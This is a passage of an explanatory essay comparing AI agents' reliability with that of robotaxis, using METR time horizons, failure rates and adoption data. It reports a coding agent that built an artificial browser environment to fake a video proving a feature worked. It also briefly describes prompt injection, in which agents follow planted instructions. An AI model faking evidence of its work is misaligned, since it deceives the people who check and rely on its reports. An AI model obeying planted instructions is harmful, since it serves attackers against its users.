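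Since 2025, the main limit has varied by place. Waymo couldn't open a driverless taxi service in New York even if its software never failed. Texas and Florida law allows companies to expand, and they are expanding quickly. California's freeway order applied only in that state, but Waymo also took its cars off freeways everywhere else, so software was still limiting the service on those roads.

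## How reliable AI agents are by the same measures

Robotaxi companies measure reliability by the miles between failures. AI agents do tasks, such as fixing a bug or analysing data, so the closest equivalent is the length of the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines length as the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

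METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to predict the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the work and doesn't mean the agent can work alone for 27 hours.

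An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, which is only 0.3 nines of reliability. To compare it with a car, we need to know how long its tasks can be if it must succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time.

### From a time horizon to nines

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. A long task has many steps, and an agent that gets one of them badly wrong usually fails the whole task. If each minute of the task carries the same risk, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

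2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the earlier formula for a clean run, with human working time in place of miles. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks. It would reach 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of a little over 2 minutes.

By the same formula, when failures are rare, making the horizon ten times longer makes failures on a given task ten times rarer, which adds one nine. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at METR's current rate. The longest horizon grew about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, which is 1.4 nines in 20 months, although METR changed its tasks during that time. Karpathy remembers each nine taking 20 to 30 months at Tesla.

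### Cars on the same scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons on software tasks with those on eight other benchmarks and for Tesla's FSD. The driving data came from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners. METR took the average distance between disengagements for each version of FSD, giving city and highway miles equal weight, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. An hour of driving without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task. METR then multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to get a 50% horizon, which assumes a constant failure rate, as Ord does.

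FSD's horizon was doubling about every 20 months, the slowest progress in any of the areas METR compared. The horizon for software tasks was doubling roughly every four months. At FSD's pace, adding a nine takes five and a half years. That figure is rough because owners may use FSD mostly where they expect it to work. It also covers only Tesla, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead.

We can do the same conversion for the other driving records, assuming an average speed of 15 mph in cities.

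| System | What counts as a failure | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Request for remote help | 12 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Best AI agents, 2026 | Failed METR task | 27 hours | 23 minutes |
| Waymo with a safety driver, 2025 | Reported disengagement | 890 hours | 13 hours |
| Human drivers where Waymo operates | Injury crash | 12,000 hours | 180 hours |
| Waymo, driverless, to June 2026 | Injury crash | 69,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

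The agents fall between Cruise's requests for help and Waymo's disengagements, but these failures differ greatly in severity. An agent fails a METR task if its work doesn't pass the final check, which is more like a taxi failing to reach its destination than a crash. METR's tests don't measure how often an agent does serious damage, so the agents can't fairly be compared with the last two rows.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

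If Ord's formula were exactly right, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) found that it was closer to a fifth, so agents fail short tasks more often than the formula predicts. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

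METR's own curve is less steep. In its 2025 comparison, doubling the length of a software task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds |
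| **Time to gain one more nine** | **12 months** | **14 months** |

The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability, but has little effect on the estimated time to reach the next nine.

Neither 99% figure is a measurement. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on the hardest tasks also affect its estimate for easy ones. METR (2026) warns that improving on very hard tasks can even lower an agent's 80% horizon. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which matches the earlier rule of 3 ÷ *r* for a failure rate of 1%. It would also need to keep the share of faulty tasks far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

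Repeated runs give stronger evidence against a single constant failure rate. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had carried the same 50% risk of failure, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many failures therefore depend on the particular task, just as a car's failures may be concentrated on a few difficult streets.

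This could also explain the short 80% horizons. Suppose an agent fails on average once an hour in half of its tasks and once every ten hours in the other half. Ord's formula holds exactly within each half. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is 1.8 hours and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a quarter as long.

A company could give its agent only the kinds of task it always gets right, much as Waymo restricts its cars to an operating domain. But six successful runs are weak evidence that an agent will always get a task right. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time will still pass six runs in a row more than half the time.

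*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another departure from a constant failure rate. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. At a constant rate, the longer tasks would cause about 15 times as many failures. An agent that fails 1% of 23-minute tasks may therefore also fail nearly 1% of 2-minute tasks, so splitting the work into short tasks would not add the expected nine of reliability.

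The 27-hour estimate is also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimate of about a year per nine is more robust than the estimate of 23 minutes. Both estimates apply only to tasks like METR's.

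### Lower success rates in real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Employees' tasks often depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of a large codebase, and it may not be obvious what a good result looks like.

OpenAI measured how its agents handle such work in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI use among its own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The 46% is an average, and results varied widely by task. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model.

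The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply actual 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google in September. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted.

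If OpenAI's two figures describe similar tasks, its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The success rate would then fall so slowly with task length that adding one more nine of reliability would take about 20 months, even if horizons in real work doubled every 3.6 months. It would take longer if Naam is right that growth is slower.

Naam discusses the objection that some of these tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the requests can't be carried out as written, no agent can have an 80% horizon. So part of the gap may come from unclear requests or missing information. But an employee given an impossible request can ask what was meant, and an agent that returns a wrong answer has still failed.

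METR has begun testing work that requires more judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, while models from a year ago were clearly below it. METR's ratings can't be converted into nines.

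### What average scores hide

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and writing short research articles. Its October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. The highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

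*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, but none of the six models met the employee standard on a single task. Both can be true because the average gives partial credit. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. A manager who has to find and fix the missing parts may still save some time, but can't leave the model to do the job alone.

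An average over single attempts can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and its mistakes are independent. If it had to answer five variants of each question correctly, its failure rate would rise from 3% to about 14%, a loss of about two thirds of a nine. The loss would be smaller if the model tended to fail every variant of the same few questions, much as GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every run.

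Poor visual perception can also make agents unreliable, which matters for office work because many agents operate software by looking at the screen. In its 2025 comparison, METR found that horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. In one of the benchmarks, more than three quarters of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A horizon 100 times shorter means about two fewer nines on a task of the same length, so a company could find its agents reliable at writing code but very unreliable at filling in forms.

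### No crash reports for agents

All of these figures come from tests or from what AI companies choose to publish about themselves. No public record of agents' failures in everyday use is comparable to the crash reports for robotaxis. Researchers can compare Waymo's crash reports with its mileage, police records and insurance claims. Outsiders have no consistent count of agents' harmful mistakes and don't know how many tasks agents attempt. When a news story describes an agent deleting somebody's files, they can't tell whether this happens once in a thousand tasks or once in a million.

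Independent reviewers may see more evidence than the public does. METR examined internal Anthropic data for a November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, Naam writes. He praises OpenAI for publishing far more detail. But OpenAI's figures also cover research tasks inside an AI company, where the users are experts likely to notice mistakes.

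A reporting rule for agents would first have to define a failure. An agent that gives up and says so has failed, but it has done much less harm than one that sends a client the wrong contract. If a company counted each as one failure, its total would have the same weakness as California's disengagement reports, which counted a trivial takeover the same as one that narrowly avoided a crash.

An agent's failures can also go unnoticed. Unlike a car crash, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may sit there for months, and the customer may never trace it to the agent. Waymo had this problem on a smaller scale when its cars drove past closure signs without braking or asking for help. A count based on customers' complaints would miss many of the mistakes that people most need to know about.

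On the other hand, AI companies could collect enough evidence much faster than robotaxi companies can. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time on some type of task, a company would need about 3,000 randomly chosen attempts without a failure. A popular agent could make that many attempts quickly, but checking them properly would take longer. At half an hour each, one person would need 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

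## Where driving differs from software and office work

Karpathy's comparison of cars with AI agents has an obvious weakness. A car's mistake can injure someone within a second, while a person can check most office work before it is used. Patel raised several objections of this kind in a conversation with Karpathy in October 2025. Karpathy granted some outright but thought serious software was closer to driving than people assume.

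### Mistakes that people can catch or undo

Patel said that people often say self-driving took so long because mistakes can do so much harm, and that a coding agent would also be hard to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. Most code doesn't have to meet that standard. A programmer can try new code on a private copy of the system, read the changes and go back to the old version if something breaks.

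Karpathy answered that breaking an important system once in seven years would be "very easy to do". Patel then pointed out that agents write code constantly, so they do seven years' worth of work in much less time. If a company runs 100 agents and each produces as much as one programmer, together they do seven years of work every 26 days. If they were as careful as human programmers, they would cause a catastrophe about once a month. A hundred human programmers would cause them just as often, but a company can add agents much faster than it can hire staff.

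Going back to the old code also doesn't undo what the new code did while it was running. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-written account of a talk, which Karpathy read through and posted, describes a mistake in an app he built to illustrate restaurant menus. His agent matched payments to user accounts by email address. Customers can pay with one address and log in with another, so the app could take someone's money without crediting the right account. A test that used the same address for both would have passed. The app's owner can refund a customer who complains, but no one can undo a leak of Social Security numbers.

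### A half-reliable agent is already useful

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and an agent either does it properly or fails. The person checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it's wrong. On average the person then spends

checking time + (1 − success rate) × 4 hours

The table shows how much of the four hours this saves.

| Agent's success rate | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 3 hours | Checking takes 4 hours |
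|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% saved | 25% lost | 50% lost |
| 90% | 65% saved | 15% saved | 10% lost |
| 99% | 74% saved | 24% saved | 1% lost |
| 99.9% | 75% saved | 25% saved | Nothing saved |

A safety driver fits the last column, because watching a trip takes as long as driving it. Even perfect software saves no labour until the company can remove the driver. An agent whose work takes an hour to check is worth using even if it succeeds only 50% of the time. This difference in checking time is probably the most important one between driving and software or office work, and it explains how AI companies can sell agents that fail far too often to work alone.

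The march of nines matters again once the company also wants to save the time spent checking. With a one-hour check, raising reliability from 90% to 99.9% increases the saving only from 65% to 75%. To save the other 25%, the company has to stop checking, and then every failure gets through.

The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a convincing video from OpenAI's coding agent Codex that showed a feature working before a certain code change and failing afterwards. Luu suspected something was off, tried it by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Accepting the video as proof would have saved time but led to a false conclusion. Luu still found the experience so promising that he began using agents more.

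People also check less as the work gets better. Karpathy said that in December 2025 the agents' code kept coming out fine until he "couldn't remember the last time" he had corrected it, and he trusted them more and more. Tesla owners are also tempted to check less when their software seldom makes a mistake, but a driver may have two seconds to notice a problem, while a programmer has hours.

### No new car and no split-second deadline

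Patel argued that every extra robotaxi requires a new car, while another session with an AI model costs little. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical.

The ease of copying software matters less for the driving precedent than it seems to, because Waymo wasn't short of cars for most of its history. Easy copying mainly affects what happens after a system is good enough. Waymo will need more than a year to build up its planned fleet, while an AI company can give a new model, along with any new faults, to all its customers on the same day.

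Patel also argued that the software in a car has to respond almost instantly, which limits the size of the model it can run, while an agent writing a report can use a much larger model and take an hour. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected some limits on speed once companies have to supply enough computing for office work on a large scale.

Extra time can add nines without any engineering. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a reliable test shows whether it has. With three independent attempts at each task, it fails all three only once in a thousand tasks, so it goes from one nine to three. But attempts usually aren't independent. If the agent always fails 5% of tasks and randomly fails about 5% of attempts at the rest, it also starts at 90%, but three attempts raise it only to 95%. METR's repeated runs, in which GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, suggest that the second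 case is more realistic.

An agent can also stop and ask for help at almost no risk, which a car on a freeway can't.

### What general models already know

Patel's strongest objection was that carmakers spent much of the decade building perception and common sense, and today's AI models already have a good deal of both. Engineers had to teach a car to recognise objects and to make sense of someone waving it down the road. Patel suggested that putting today's models to work in a new field would be like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, "which is hard but not like a 10-year-long task".

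Karpathy wasn't sure how much capability general models provide without extra work. He agreed that they are an advantage, and that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build because it isn't a by-product of a larger one. But he said the models were still fallible and had many gaps.

He had just run into one that autumn while writing nanochat, a small ChatGPT-like system of about 8,000 lines. In remarks collected by Willison, he said he found coding agents "net unhelpful" for the work. The program did several things in unusual ways, and the agents kept misreading it because they had seen the usual ones so often. For example, Karpathy had replaced a standard component with his own version, and the agents kept trying to put the standard one back.

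Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about this too. Waymo told Axios that it doesn't see better AI as a shortcut. Its younger competitor Wayve claims that its general model adapts to new environments in weeks rather than years, according to *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Both could be right, because a car that adapts to a city in weeks may still need a safety driver there.

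Patel's comparison with a new city is also the most favourable one. Waymo expanded quickly into its latest cities, but its software failed on freeways more than once. Nobody can tell in advance whether moving an agent that is good at programming to accounting will be more like entering a new city or driving on freeways.

### More kinds of task, and people who attack

Karpathy thought software was the harder problem in one respect. Driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, he said, and software engineering has "more surface area". A company can start with the tasks its agents do well, as Waymo started with the suburbs of Phoenix, so this doesn't have to slow agents down everywhere. But if each kind of work has its own long tail of rare cases, companies will have to repeat the march of nines for each one, including some with markets too small to cover the cost.

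Hostile users are a bigger difference. The arithmetic of nines treats failures as accidents. If a flaw appears once in a billion ordinary uses, the program's owner may never hear of it, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. Karpathy wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI's best coding agent can find and exploit such flaws, so attackers no longer need much skill. Agents that read email or web pages are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text and the agent follows them as if its user had written them.

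People deliberately obstruct robotaxis too, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent of putting a cone on a Waymo would be. A cone stops only one car, whereas a planted instruction that fools one copy of an AI agent will probably fool the other copies.

Defenders can use agents too. In his talk, Karpathy proposed a job interview in which a programmer uses agents to build a secure system and other agents then try to break it. This kind of testing finds rare failures quickly, and road testing has no good equivalent.

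### How fast the feedback loop can run

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly uses self-driving cars as evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. For the cars, better software could drive in more realistic conditions, which gave engineers better data for improving the software. AlphaZero completed its loop in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before.

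Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder form of this outside driving. An agent that books travel or answers customers does less damage than a car when it fails, but still too much for a company to simply let it learn from its mistakes on real customers. Much of what employees know is also not written down. The loop may therefore have to run separately in each industry, or even in each company, and companies may not want to share their data.

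Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the essay, accepts that self-driving cars needed field trials. It gives the example of a parking lot where idle Waymos crowded together at night and honked at one another, which few engineers would have thought to simulate. But it notes that the essay assumes other fields will need field trials too.

Software is the clearest case where that assumption fails. In November 2025 Karpathy wrote that AI can learn a task well if it can "practice" it, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score. Programming meets all three conditions. A driving simulator does too, but it has to imitate the people on the road, while a software test runs the actual program. Much office work is closer to driving in this respect, because the result depends on how a client or colleague reacts.

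Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow mainly because of safety and because people and organisations take a long time to adapt. The driving record supports the first reason better than the second. They point out that factories needed decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Riders didn't have to reorganise anything to use robotaxis, which work much like other taxis. Offices may have to change a lot more to use AI, so in this respect driving could make AI adoption look easier than it will be.

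Their view has shifted little since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the pace of transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the argument holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves.

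### AI that helps to improve AI

An early form of this already exists. In March 2026 Karpathy left a coding agent alone for two days to speed up the training of a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the same method overnight on one of the company's models and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. Critics said that such automated tuning was years old. Karpathy replied that the older methods were useless by comparison, because his agent could read, write any code and learn from earlier attempts.

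The agent was tuning a smaller model rather than itself, and it had 630 lines of code to work on and one score to improve. Progress on rare failures can't be scored as quickly, because somebody has to check thousands of attempts to see whether the failures have become rarer.

Faster engineering also doesn't shorten the wait for failures to appear in real use. Suppose adding a nine of reliability takes 24 months, half for engineering and half for that wait. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the nine still takes more than 13 months.

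Zvi Mowshowitz, who also criticised Karpathy's other forecasts, gives acceleration much more weight. He wrote in October 2025 that a decade for agents "seems like an eternity". He thought it made no sense to expect the next ten years to resemble the last ten, because AI was already speeding up AI research and investment was enormous. People who take acceleration seriously still differ widely on how likely it is to happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, leading to AIs more competent than any human expert, at over 50%. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

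### Karpathy's forecast a year later

Karpathy predicted that it would take a decade of work to build an agent that a company could employ like an intern. He said agents couldn't yet remember what people told them, use a computer properly or handle enough kinds of input. "It just feels like a decade to me," he told Patel, a guess based on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

Karpathy's tone changed within weeks. The table draws on his posts and three articles: The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (2026), and 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026, in Chinese).

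| Date | What Karpathy said or did |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer |
| January 2026 | Wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, and that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand |
| February 2026 | Wrote that coding agents "basically work", with "a number of asterisks" |
| March 2026 | Described himself as in a "state of psychosis" over what agents might make possible |
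| April 2026 | Explained that coding had advanced fastest because tests can score it and businesses pay well for it |
| May 2026 | Joined Anthropic, to work on training its models |
| June 2026 | Wrote that his own demand for software was growing substantially |

He has worked for a company that sells coding agents since May, which is a reason to discount what he has said from then on. But he changed his mind five months before he took the job.

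He doesn't withdraw the forecast of a decade in any of these remarks, and nearly all of them are about programming. An agent that programs well may still be unable to do the rest of an intern's job, just as a robotaxi can work well in Phoenix while people everywhere still need a driver's licence. The forecast could still turn out right for the agent he described, but it was a poor guide to how soon agents would change his own work, since that took two months.

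A small gain in reliability can cause a sudden change like this. In the earlier example of a four-hour task with a one-hour check, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time wastes its user's time, because checking the work and redoing the failures takes 4.2 hours on average. At 30%, the average falls to 3.8 hours, and the agent is worth using. That gain is less than a tenth of a nine, but it gives the programmer a reason to work differently. Driving had no such intermediate point, because a taxi company saves nothing until it can do without the driver.

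### Adoption in 2026

Programmers have gone furthest in using agents. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, one programmer estimates that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% in 2026, though they still sometimes need direction. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, says the bottleneck has moved to testing. The formula predicts this, since the work still has to be checked when an agent gets better at doing it.

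Agents also do best where there are good tests. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid, a program for building web pages, over 20 years. In March Lütke used an agent to speed it up, and after about 120 automated experiments it ran 53% faster on his benchmarks. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without the program's 974 existing tests, which could show at once whether a change had broken something.

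Enthusiasts wrote these accounts about work that suits agents. OpenAI measured success rates among its own researchers that were much lower than the accounts suggest.

AI use is much lighter outside software. A Microsoft report cited by 凤凰网 found that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, from 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates to an average of 16.2% across the poorer countries of the global South. Most of these users probably don't delegate work to it. Karpathy guesses that one to two billion people occasionally use a free chatbot, but that only about 20 million, or one in 400 people worldwide, use the best models for complex projects. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an American survey found that 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

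Customer service is likely to be one of the first areas where agents work alone, because many requests are simple and an agent can pass the rest to a person. The company can choose how much risk to take. If an agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, staff can correct the ten mistakes. If it gives one customer in a thousand wrong information about a cancelled flight, some will miss a connection before anyone notices. Usage figures like Microsoft's don't show how many companies have let agents take either risk.

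Medicine moves more slowly, and an older case shows why. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A prescription is strong evidence of sepsis in old records, but on the ward it comes only after the doctor has spotted the problem. The tool was much simpler AI than today's agents, but any system can do well on a test that includes part of the answer in its inputs.

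Better AI doesn't remove the other delays in medicine either. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays an example from Kapoor and his colleagues in which AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to redesign the trials rather than as proof that the sceptics are right.

### Which work resembles driving

Tasks within a single profession vary a great deal in how much harm a mistake does, how easily the work can be checked and whether a mistake can be undone. When a lawyer's AI agent sorts incoming requests by area of law, its work is easy to check. A court filing is harder to check because preparing it involves judgments on which good lawyers disagree. The table therefore rates tasks rather than whole jobs, and its ratings are rough.

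| Work done by an agent with nobody checking | Cost of a mistake | How easy to check | Can people undo it? | Fit with driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small program for personal use | Low | Easy, by running it | Yes | Poor |
| Changes to well-tested code, before release | Low | Easy, with automatic tests | Yes | Poor |
| Simple customer requests, such as refunds | Low to medium | Fairly easy, and customers complain | Mostly | Partial |
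| Research reports and spreadsheets | Medium, sometimes high | Slow, and errors can stay hidden | Until someone acts on them | Partial |
| Code that handles payments or personal data | High | Hard, since attackers look for what tests miss | Payments often, leaks never | Good |
| Court filings | High | Slow, and only for experts | Sometimes | Good |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Very high | Hard, since the outcome may come late | Often not | Very good |

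The heading of the first column matters most. If a lawyer reads every filing before it goes to court, the agent needs far fewer nines, and it saves time as long as reading a filing is faster than writing one. The driving precedent is about removing that review. It is a good reason to expect agents to help with nearly all of this work years before companies let them do the tasks in the lower half of the table alone.

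Companies can also move a task up the table by changing how they do it. They can hold large payments for a day, or give new code to 1% of customers first. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Afterward, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A halt gives people time to find the fault before it does more damage, but stopping a car on a freeway is less safe.
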